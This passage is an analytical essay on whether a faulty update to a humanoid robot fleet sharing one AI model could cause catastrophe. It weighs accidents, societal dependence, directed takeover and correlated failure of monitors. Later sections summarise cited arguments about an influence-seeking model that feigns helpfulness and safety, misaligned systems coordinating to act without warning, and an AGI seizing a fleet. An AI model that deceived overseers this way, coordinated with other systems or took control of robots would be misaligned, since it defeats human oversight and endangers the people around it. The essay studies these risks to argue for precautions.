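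Calculating a death rate also requires the number of robot-hours, which Layne does not give. If we assume that American workplaces had 200,000 robots on average, each working 4,000 hours a year, the 41 deaths would amount to one per 500 million robot-hours. At that rate, 100 million household humanoids would kill one or two people in two days, compared with 80 for the steady fault described above.

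The industrial record cannot show which figure is more accurate. Most of the dead were workers near large machines that normally operate behind fences, and the deaths had many causes besides software. Homes have children and no fences, but household robots should also be weaker than machines that move car parts. Above all, the record covers robots in ordinary use, while the estimates depend on what happens after a particular fault appears in every robot in a fleet.

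### Forecasts of humanoid numbers

The estimates for 100 million and one billion humanoids matter only if such fleets are likely to exist. Bank of America Institute's *Physical AI, part 2* (2026) forecasts shipments of 90,000 humanoids in 2026, 1.2 million in 2030 and 10 million in 2035. The 2026 forecast already looks high, since Counterpoint counted just over 38,000 in the first nine months of the year, though the two may define humanoids differently. For 2030, IDC expects less than half of Bank of America's figure. For 2035, Goldman Sachs (2024) forecast 1.4 million, a seventh of Bank of America's figure. Goldman's forecast is older, and the firm had just quadrupled it to reach that number, so a current one might be closer to Bank of America's.

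Bank of America expects 300 million humanoids in use by 2040 and three billion by 2060, 62% of them in homes. Morgan Stanley still expected one billion by 2050 when it updated its figures in May 2026, according to CnTechPost's *Humanoid robots to consolidate China's export dominance, Morgan Stanley says* (2026). But Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* (2025) put only 80 million of them in homes and about 930 million in industry and commerce. On those 2025 figures, even if every household humanoid ran the same model, the fleet would be smaller than 100 million in 2050.

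Bank of America's forecasts are hard to reconcile with each other. The annual shipments it forecasts for 2025 to 2035 add up to about 29 million robots. To reach its forecast of 300 million in use by 2040, makers would have to sell more than 270 million from 2036 to 2040, even if no robot wore out. Sales would need to grow by about 63% a year over that period, but the bank forecasts that growth will slow to 43% in 2035.

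Bank of America expects humanoid shipments to grow by 86% a year for ten years. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) calculates that launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket grew by 38% a year for eight years, which he calls very high for a complex technology. Humanoid production should be easier to scale up than rocket launches, so the comparison does not rule the forecast out, but much would have to go right for shipments to grow that fast.

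### Reasons to expect slower growth

Brooks doubts that humanoids will soon be useful enough to sell in such numbers. The human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, and he describes an experiment in which a woman took four times as long as usual to light a match after her fingertips were numbed. He writes that Tesla and Figure, another humanoid maker, collect only visual data to teach their robots dexterity, and that other large companies do not say what they collect. In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, he predicts that robots' dexterity will remain "pathetic" compared with that of human hands beyond 2036, and that walking humanoids will stay too dangerous to be close to people unless someone invents new mechanics for them.

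He also expects homes to be harder than factories. He predicts that an affordable robot able to get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter, will arrive in 2035 at the earliest. Selling it in large numbers would take longer. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he argues that software typically needs 20 years or more to go from a solid product to mass adoption, and hardware even longer. Brooks has a commercial interest, because his company sells wheeled warehouse robots, but he has published dated predictions since 2018 and reviews them every year.

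Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, worries more about repairs and cost. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate with Ajeya Cotra of the AI-testing organisation METR, he recalls seeing Starship's delivery robots, which are little more than boxes on wheels. They worked well, and he expected them to be everywhere soon, but six years later the company had grown far less than that. A humanoid has many more parts to break. If a motor in its elbow wears out after a week, nobody will pay for it, and a simpler machine can often do 90% of the job for less. Lee expects 10 to 20 years to pass between a prototype with all the abilities of a human body and the first 100 million or billion affordable robots, and he does not think such a prototype is close.

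Cotra thinks poor software holds humanoids back more than poor bodies do. If she is right, better models could make existing designs useful quite suddenly, and demand might then rise. She asked Lee whether he would extrapolate the trend if the bodies were good enough and production doubled every year. He agreed that manufacturing would then be fairly predictable, but said the cost of repairs would not be.

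Carmakers are testing humanoid robots in single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers per plant, according to Susanne Bieller of the International Federation of Robotics, in a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. Trials this small are consistent with humanoids spreading either slowly or quickly.

### When 100 million robots could share a model

The dates in the table assume that one model runs 30% of all humanoids, roughly Agibot's share of shipments in the third quarter of 2026. They also assume that half of all humanoids are in homes, except where Morgan Stanley gives its own figure. For the banks, they assume steady growth between forecasts. Morgan Stanley's growth starts from 13 million humanoids in use by 2035, the figure reported in OODA Loop's *Humanoid robots seen as $5 trillion global opportunity at Morgan Stanley*. The first row follows the trend in Cotra's question, which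 she did not offer as a forecast. It starts from 50,000 shipments in 2026 and does not subtract robots that wear out.

| View | 100 million on one model, in all uses | 100 million on one model, in homes |
|---|---|---|
| Production doubles every year | 2038 | 2039 |
| Bank of America Institute | about 2041 | about 2047 |
| Morgan Stanley | about 2046 | after 2050 |
| Lee | at least 10 to 20 years after a fully capable prototype | no date given |
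| Brooks | no date given | after 2055 |

The date given for Brooks is 20 years after his earliest date for an affordable household robot. Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years covers humanoids of all makes combined, so a single fleet of 100 million would probably take longer. A billion robots on one model would be a third of the three billion humanoids Bank of America expects in 2060, or all of those Morgan Stanley forecasts for 2050.

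The 30% share could easily be wrong. If many makers licensed a model from one supplier, as phone makers do with operating systems, that model's share might be 60%. That would bring the dates for all uses forward by only one or two years, but it would move Bank of America's date for homes from about 2047 to about 2041. If countries insisted on their own models, the share could be much smaller.

The number of robots and the rate of injury are also connected. If Brooks is right that walking humanoids are too dangerous to be near people, regulators and customers will keep them out of homes until their falls are much safer. A fault that made a fleet of 100 million fall would then injure fewer people than it would with today's robots. Safer falls would not reduce other harms, such as a robot holding an old woman in her chair.

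## The arguments that a fleet failure could be a catastrophe

Even an update that made 100 million household robots swing their arms would probably kill tens of thousands of people, far fewer than the ten million deaths that Bostrom and Cirkovic would call a global catastrophe. But that estimate assumes that robots hit people only by chance and that nobody depends on the robots for survival. Three arguments lead to much larger numbers. In the accident argument, both assumptions hold but the fault is much worse. In the stoppage argument, the robots stop working after people have come to depend on them for survival. In the directed-failure argument, an attacker or an AI system chooses what the robots do.

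In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) study how AI could lead to human extinction, a far greater loss than a fleet failure is likely to cause. They point out that evidence for one step of such an argument does not automatically support the others, so each step needs its own evidence.

### A fault that acts in most of a fleet

The accident argument has four premises:

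1. One learned model controls about 100 million robots that are strong enough to injure people.
2. An update gives the model a serious fault that passes testing.
3. The fault acts in most of the robots before the maker contains it.
4. The fault causes grave harm each time it acts.

If the fault acted in 60 million robots and killed somebody one time in six, ten million people would die. The premises differ greatly in how close anything has come to them:

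| Premise | Closest precedent | How the precedent falls short |
|---|---|---|
| One model in 100 million strong robots | 3.2 million Teslas with FSD software | about a thirtieth of the size, and each car has a driver |
| A serious fault passes testing | Volvo's brake software, CrowdStrike's file | it does not fall short |
| The fault acts in most robots before containment | CrowdStrike's file crashed 8.5 million computers after a release of 78 minutes | some computers never received the file, and none of them could move |
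| Each activation causes grave harm | none | |

A fleet of 100 million robots sharing one model is plausible, because many makers can use the same model. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that only well-resourced companies can afford to train the most advanced models, so everyone else has few to build on. Fleets may still never grow so large, because many companies make humanoids and governments may insist on models from their own countries. Even the fastest growth considered earlier would not produce a fleet of that size before 2038.

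Testers would notice most faults this dangerous in the first robot they switched on, which is the best objection to the premise about testing. But they would miss a dormant fault if the tests left out its trigger. Tests are also less dependable for robots than for ordinary software, because a simulated kitchen, for example, can differ from a real one in a way that matters to the result. *Open questions in physical AI safety* argues that trial runs, isolated test environments and rollbacks give guarantees for purely digital systems but only estimates for systems with bodies.

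A maker might also contain the fault before it acted in most robots. Suppose the fault acts when a robot next starts a task, and starting times are spread evenly over the day. If the maker stopped the fleet in 78 minutes, the fault would have acted in only about 5% of the robots. The fault could realistically act in most robots before the maker stopped them only if it had a trigger such as a particular date and time, which can reach even robots on standby.

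The premise about grave harm is the weakest, as the estimate for swinging arms suggests. A separate safety layer would make such harm even less likely. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) analyses self-driving systems in which this kind of layer checks part of the machine-learning software. A fault in that part can cause an accident only if the safety layer also has a fault.

Someone defending the premise could reply that a learned fault might make a robot aim its movements at people rather than move randomly. Tamkin, Keeling and colleagues suggest in the Stanford University report *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) that robots trained to imitate people in videos might try to punch their operators if the videos included boxing. Safety layers also have gaps. The layer described in *Synergistic Simplex* guards against missed obstacles but not against a car misjudging its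 lane. Likewise, a controller that limits a household robot's force would not stop it from handing someone the wrong medicine.

These replies show that an accidental fault could be worse than random swinging, but not that it could kill one person for every six robots. Most people would survive a single wrong dose, and many would notice it. A robot that aimed its punches would still have to be strong enough to kill, and it would have to act as if it wanted to keep hitting people who ran away, so the failure would no longer be an undirected accident.

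### When people depend on the robots

In the influential *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI-safety researcher Paul Christiano imagines a society that depends more and more on machine-learning systems until it can no longer recover from a "correlated automation failure", in which many automated systems fail together. The collapse starts with a local shock, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems misbehave in the unusual conditions and make the disturbance worse. This pushes other systems further from the conditions they were trained in, so they fail too, while frightened people also make mistakes.

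Engineers call a series of failures a cascade when each one helps to cause the next. A bad update could start a cascade by stopping every warehouse robot in a country. The robots would all stop for the same reason, but empty shops might then lead to panic buying and blocked roads, which could keep technicians from reaching the robots.

In Christiano's account, some AI systems also seek influence and turn against people once this becomes worthwhile. The stoppage argument needs only the dependence and the failure:

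1. People come to depend on robots for something they cannot do without for long, such as food, care, transport or power.
2. A mistaken update stops the robots.
3. People cannot replace the robots' work before stocks run out.

A society could come to depend on robots to this extent without anyone choosing it, although none does today and a sensible government would keep alternatives for anything vital. A supermarket chain that closes its last manual warehouse saves money immediately, while the harm from having no fallback would be spread over the whole country and may never occur. Alt and colleagues add that workplaces are redesigned to suit machines, as warehouses and ports already have been, and compare the difficulty of reversing this to that of undoing decades of city planning for cars.

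Christiano also discussed dependence in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, where he imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI workers. He argued that people would by then have no other options, and that the AI system would be powerful enough to prevent them from reversing the change. Robots that simply stopped working would not resist, but the lack of alternatives would be just as serious.

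A mistaken update can stop many machines, as CrowdStrike's did, and the stoppage in Wuhan shows that many robots can halt together even if an update was not the cause. One maker's update would leave competitors' robots working, and they could take over part of the load unless they used the same cloud service. But few companies keep enough idle robots to replace a rival's whole fleet.

Stopping can also do lasting damage. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) gives the example of a chemical plant where a failure in the scheduling software halts cooling or mixing and damages the plant. A software fault that takes an hour to repair could then shut the plant down for months.

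### How long the stocks would last

Whether people can replace the work in time depends on how much they have in stock, how much they can do by hand, and how long the repair takes. Let *S* be the stock in days of normal use, *m* the share of the work that people can do without robots, and *R* the repair time in days. If none of the robots return until the repair is complete, the stock has to cover a share of 1 − *m* every day:

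*Days until stocks run out = S / (1 − m)*

In a hypothetical country of 50 million people, robot warehouses and driverless lorries supply food, doing work that would otherwise take a million people. Homes and shops hold seven days' stock. When an update stops the robots, 200,000 people have the skill and time to do the work, so *m* is 20% and the stock lasts 7 / 0.8 = 8.75 days. If the repair takes 20 days, the country spends more than 11 of them with only a fifth of its normal food supply.

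Robots that return gradually make a great difference. If they come back at a steady rate over the 20 days, the missing share starts at 1 − *m* and falls to zero after *R*(1 − *m*) days. The total amount missing is the area of a triangle:

*Missing supply = R × (1 − m)² / 2*

With *m* at 20%, this is 6.4 days' food, which the seven-day stock covers. The table also shows the result if only 50,000 people can do the work.

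| How robots return | Work people can do | Stocks last | Shortage after that |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| All on day 20 | 20% | 8.75 days | 11.25 days with 20% of normal supply |
| All on day 20 | 5% | 7.4 days | 12.6 days with 5% of normal supply |
| Steadily over 20 days | 20% | throughout | none |
| Steadily over 20 days | 5% | 10 days | 9 days, with supply rising from 55% to normal |

Even the worst of these cases would not starve most of the 50 million people, because healthy adults can survive for weeks on very little food. Infants and people who were already ill would be in much greater danger. If human workers supplied 20% of the normal amount of food, rationing everyone to 70% from the first day would make the stock last 14 days instead of 8.75.

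The repair time is also rather pessimistic for a software fault. CrowdStrike's customers had almost all their computers back online after ten days. If the robots in the example returned steadily over ten days, even a country whose people could do only 5% of the work would lose just 4.5 days' food. A stoppage would have to last well beyond a month, or damage the supply system itself, to cause mass starvation.

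Other services have smaller reserves. Few homes store several days' drinking water, and if robots kept the power stations running, a stoppage could leave technicians without the electricity to charge and reprogram the robots. Care cannot be stored at all. If 100 million homes had robots and 2% of those homes included someone who needed help to eat or drink, two million people would need another helper within a day or two. Most adults could give that help without training, but somebody would first have to find out who needed it, perhaps from records on the failed servers.

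Power is the most worrying of these examples because so much else depends on it, including water pumps and repairing the robots. Societies would also have the strongest reason to keep a separate control system for power.

### Whether people could still do the work

After years without practice, people could probably do a smaller share of the work by hand. Alt and colleagues refer to the "ironies of automation", the problem that people whose work is automated lose the practical understanding they need to do it, maintain the machines or control the process. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues similarly argue that if robots repaired infrastructure, trained people might be scarce just when they were needed.

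Retirement alone would remove many experienced workers. If their ages are evenly spread over 40-year careers and nobody new joins, a quarter will have retired after ten years and half after 20. The rest will have other jobs and may have forgotten a good deal. Almost anyone could take over carrying boxes, but restarting an electricity grid by hand requires people who practise it. Experienced workers would also need equipment that people can operate, such as lorries with steering wheels.

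A fallback would therefore last only if somebody paid for regular drills, manual controls and training. Extra stock can compensate for some of the lost skill. In the example where repairs proceed steadily over 20 days, a country whose human capacity has fallen from 20% to 5% can avoid the shortage by holding just over nine days' food instead of seven. Storing the extra food might well be cheaper than keeping 150,000 people trained, although nobody can store electricity or nursing care in the same way.

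The stoppage argument is more convincing than the accident argument because it does not require any robot to strike anyone. Its main uncertainty is whether people would let themselves depend on a service with small reserves and no manual fallback. A stoppage could endanger hundreds of millions of people only if several countries depended in this way on the same fleet, or on fleets that failed together.

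### When something chooses what the robots do

The estimate for swinging arms depended on chance at every step. An attacker or a misaligned model, meaning one with goals its makers did not intend, could choose when and how the robots acted. Chance would no longer determine how many robots acted or how much harm each one did. The directed-failure argument has three premises:

1. Many robots that can seriously harm people accept new instructions or software from a distance.
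2. An attacker or a misaligned model gains control of a large share of them.
3. It uses the robots to cause mass harm before people can stop them.

Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) develop this argument in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper for RAND, an American policy research organisation. They worry about robots that combine mobility, skilled hands and enough computing power to run artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. They write that such robots might be "one software update or hack away" from serving an enemy. They also consider an AGI system acting on its own.

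Their conclusions are more moderate than that phrase suggests. They expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most contexts, and think existing safety and security practices could mitigate those risks if makers applied them properly. They acknowledge that experts disagree about when AGI will arrive. Their most detailed scenario, a coordinated attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, would put about a million people at direct risk, so an attack would have to be 200 times as large to endanger 200 million.

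The first premise already holds for some fleets, since over-the-air updates and remote instructions are ordinary features. Makers could limit them. One policy that Vermeer and colleagues discuss would let robots receive software only while resting at an authorised charging station and connected by cable. This would prevent an update from changing a robot mid-task. But a household robot that charges every day could still receive a bad update within a day, so the rule would not replace a staged release.

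A large fleet would be hard to take over, because a competent maker signs its updates, restricts who can release them and watches for intruders. But Alt and colleagues note that researchers have documented security weaknesses in many robots and in the models that control them. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) lists physical harm from malicious use among the main risks of robots with advanced AI. The whole fleet may share one weakness, so an attacker might not have to break into each robot separately.

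It is less clear that anything able to control the robots would want to cause mass harm. Few criminals would gain from it, and a state would risk retaliation. A commenter on Christiano's post similarly argued that the AI systems with the most influence also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would have reason to police one another. The commenter compared the danger to every world leader launching a coup at once, which would be disastrous but is very unlikely.

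Another commenter replied that an AI system might expect people to take its influence away eventually, or expect to seize more during a crisis than it could gain by following the rules. The same commenter added that in China's warlord era, many commanders took power at around the same time without a strong agreement between them. The first commenter thought that coordination would be difficult among systems about as powerful as companies but fairly easy among those about as powerful as countries. No robot's model is close to either level today, so this disagreement is about much more capable systems.

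People could also switch the robots off or wait for their batteries to run down. These defences would work best if the robots were slow or few, and much less well if they also ran the power grid and delivered food. A directed failure would therefore be more dangerous in a society that already depended on its robots.

### How a mistaken update could lead to a directed failure

A mistaken update is relevant to this argument only if it creates an agent that directs the robots towards harm, or frees an existing one. An update that makes robots fall down does neither, even if the falls injure many people.

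A safety update could let an attacker control the robots by removing a check on who may send commands. The maker might even remove the check deliberately, for example to let emergency services steer any robot away from a fire. If the maker protected that access poorly, an attacker could use it to steer robots towards people. The update would endanger everyone near the fleet as soon as it arrived, although nobody would be harmed unless an attacker used the access.

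Developers could create a harmful agent by mistake only if a training error produced a model that could pass their tests. Christiano describes such a model, which seeks influence and has learned that performing well is the best way to get it. Training would then reward the model for looking helpful, and giving more work to the systems that seemed safest would encourage it to seem safe. People would probably need automated monitors to catch such a model, but those monitors could develop the same fault.

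Christiano thought it very plausible that training would produce influence-seeking behaviour by default, but he did not know how often. In the discussion below his post, he said he expected people to solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe in the median case. Nobody has shown that a safety update gave a commercial robot's model influence-seeking goals. Such goals are the most speculative route from a mistaken update to mass deaths, and the one with the fewest physical limits on the harm.

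### A backup that runs the same model

All three arguments become stronger if the systems that should prevent a disaster share the fault that causes it. In 2021, Tamkin and colleagues wrote about this risk in foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. They wrote that if the same foundation model serves several critical functions, a weakness in it could cause failures across those functions or their failsafes.

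Suppose one foundation model controls a hospital's delivery robots and an adapted version of it monitors the corridors for accidents. If the model does not recognise a patient lying under a white sheet, a robot could run over the patient and the monitor would raise no alarm. The hospital might think it had two protections when both depended on the same ability to recognise the patient. The same could happen on a larger scale if a country's food robots and the system for assigning emergency workers used the same model.

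In *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, Steinhardt (2021) agreed with the Stanford report that homogenization, the growing use of the same few models, is important, but criticised the report for not following the idea to its logical conclusions. He also stressed emergence, the tendency of models to acquire new behaviour as they grow. Together, the two trends mean a new version of a model could behave in an unfamiliar way everywhere at once.

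Evan Hubinger, an AI-safety researcher, argued in 2020 that even AI systems from different organisations would probably be alike. Training an advanced model costs far more than running another copy, so most organisations would buy or license an existing one. Competitors would copy a method that had already worked, because a failed training run would be expensive. Developers would also use the first advanced systems to help build later ones. Hubinger concluded that either nearly all of these systems would have the goals their developers intended or nearly all would not. In his view, systems with the wrong goals could coordinate easily and so might act without warning.

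A critic replied that developers adapt models to different tasks with different data, which could give the models different goals. The critic added that even identical systems might conflict if each had self-interested goals, and expected that a less capable system would try to deceive people and get caught, which would serve as a warning. Hubinger answered that a sufficiently general model would probably keep its goals when developers adapted it to a new task, though he was uncertain. The disagreement matters for robots because warehouse robots and home helpers might use the same base model with very different further training.

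Newer experiments add to the evidence that similar models make similar mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) tested language models on sets of 50 forecasting questions. When two agents ran the same model, their errors had a correlation of 0.679 on average. With *N* agents and a correlation of *ρ*, the number of independent agents that would be equally useful is:

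*N / [1 + (N − 1) ρ]*

Ten agents with this correlation are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Even a million would be equivalent to only about 1.5, because the equivalent number approaches 1/*ρ* as agents are added. In the experiment, a market of ten agents with honest instructions was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent (70.2%).

A backup's value depends on how often it fails when the main system has failed. If two agents are each wrong 30% of the time and their errors are independent, the second is wrong in 30% of the cases where the first is wrong. If their errors have a correlation of 0.679, the second is wrong in about 78% of those cases. A second copy would therefore catch fewer than a quarter of the first one's mistakes.

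Using models from different developers may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Likely reasons include shared internet training data, similar training on human feedback and similar designs. But some of the correlation arises because an unexpected event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

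*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes a more general version of this objection. Two models may both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones without depending on each other, so the amount of "excess" agreement depends on what researchers compare it with. The objection affects the choice of remedy more than the size of the danger. If a robot and its monitor both fail in thick smoke, the people there are in the same danger whether or not the failures share a cause. But the operator would gain little from a monitor with a different camera model, and more from one that sensed heat or sound.

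None of these experiments tested robots, and questions about the future are much harder than most tasks a robot performs. The correlations cannot predict how often two robot models would fail together in an emergency, but they make it unreasonable to assume without testing that the failures would be independent.

Dung and Mai (2025) apply the same reasoning to AI safety methods. Several methods can back each other up only to the extent that they do not fail together. An intelligent attacker makes this harder, because it can look for a way around each method and combine what it finds, even if the methods would rarely fail together by chance.

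### Why the probabilities cannot simply be multiplied

It is tempting to give each premise a probability and multiply them. This is correct only if each probability takes the earlier premises into account:

*P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B if A is true) × P(C if A and B are true)*

Using the ordinary probability of each premise instead can make a catastrophe look far too unlikely. Suppose a fleet of 100 million robots exists, and there is a 90% chance that its maker is careful and a 10% chance that it is careless. For a careful maker, there is a 1% chance that a serious fault passes testing, a 1% chance that the fault acts in most robots before containment, and a 1% chance that it causes grave harm each time it acts. For a careless maker, each chance is 50%. The three events are independent within each group.

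When we don't know which kind of maker it is, the probability that all three premises hold is about one in 80. Almost all of that risk comes from a careless maker, which has a one-in-eight chance of meeting all three. Multiplying the premises' individual probabilities, 5.9% each, gives about one in 4,900, which is too low because the premises are not independent. Carelessness makes all three more likely, just as shared software makes robots likely to fail together.

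Multiplying the probabilities of a fault being grave and of it escaping testing can also overstate the risk of catastrophe, because testers search hardest for grave faults. Suppose one fault in ten is grave and one in ten escapes testing, but testers miss only one grave fault in 100. Then one fault in 1,000 is both grave and undetected, whereas multiplying the two overall rates would give one in 100.

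The three arguments also share causes, so their probabilities cannot simply be added. All three are more likely to come true if very large fleets use one model. If each had a 1% chance, the chance of at least one coming true could be anywhere from 1% to 3%. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly reject using a single multiplication to estimate all AI risks, because different routes to disaster depend on different conditions.

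### What a small chance justifies

A very small chance of a very large loss can justify a precaution. Suppose a rule allows an update to reach only a tenth of a large fleet in its first week. By delaying repairs, the rule costs 50 lives a year on average. It also reduces the chance of a failure that would kill ten million people. The two effects balance if:

*Reduction in yearly chance = 50 / 10 million = 1 in 200,000*

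If the rule reduces the yearly chance of such a failure by more than this, it saves lives on average. But nobody can tell whether that chance is one in 100,000 or one in ten million, because even a century without a catastrophe would be consistent with both.

Ignoring the risk until there is better evidence would be a mistake, because the best evidence for a catastrophic failure would be the failure itself, and by then the harm would be done. It would also be a mistake to accept almost any sacrifice to avoid ten million deaths, because one can imagine a catastrophe following from either choice in nearly every decision. A slow release might delay the one update that would have stopped an attacker, and a ban on household robots would lose the lives those robots could have saved.

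Precautions that also help with ordinary failures avoid much of this difficulty. A staged release catches small faults, and extra food is useful in a flood or a strike. These measures may be worth their cost even if the chance of catastrophe is close to zero. Restrictions on what robots can do are harder to justify this way, and Vermeer and colleagues find few, if any, that would reduce the risk without an economic cost. They favour robots with only the abilities their work requires, and bans on the most dangerous combinations, such as generally capable robots with AGI and weapons in civilian use. They also want governments to start early, while designs and standards are still cheap to change.

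*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) warns that an error in a leading model could bring an industry to a halt, and asks whether some critical systems should avoid foundation models altogether. Large banks must hold capital in proportion to their risks, and the paper suggests that regulators could apply the same principle to AI companies by requiring them to invest in safety research. For a robot fleet, the equivalent of bank capital could be food stocks, trained workers and spare robots with different software, in amounts that grow with the number of people who depend on the fleet. Most of these reserves would stand idle for years, so a company under pressure to cut costs would probably keep too few unless the law required more.
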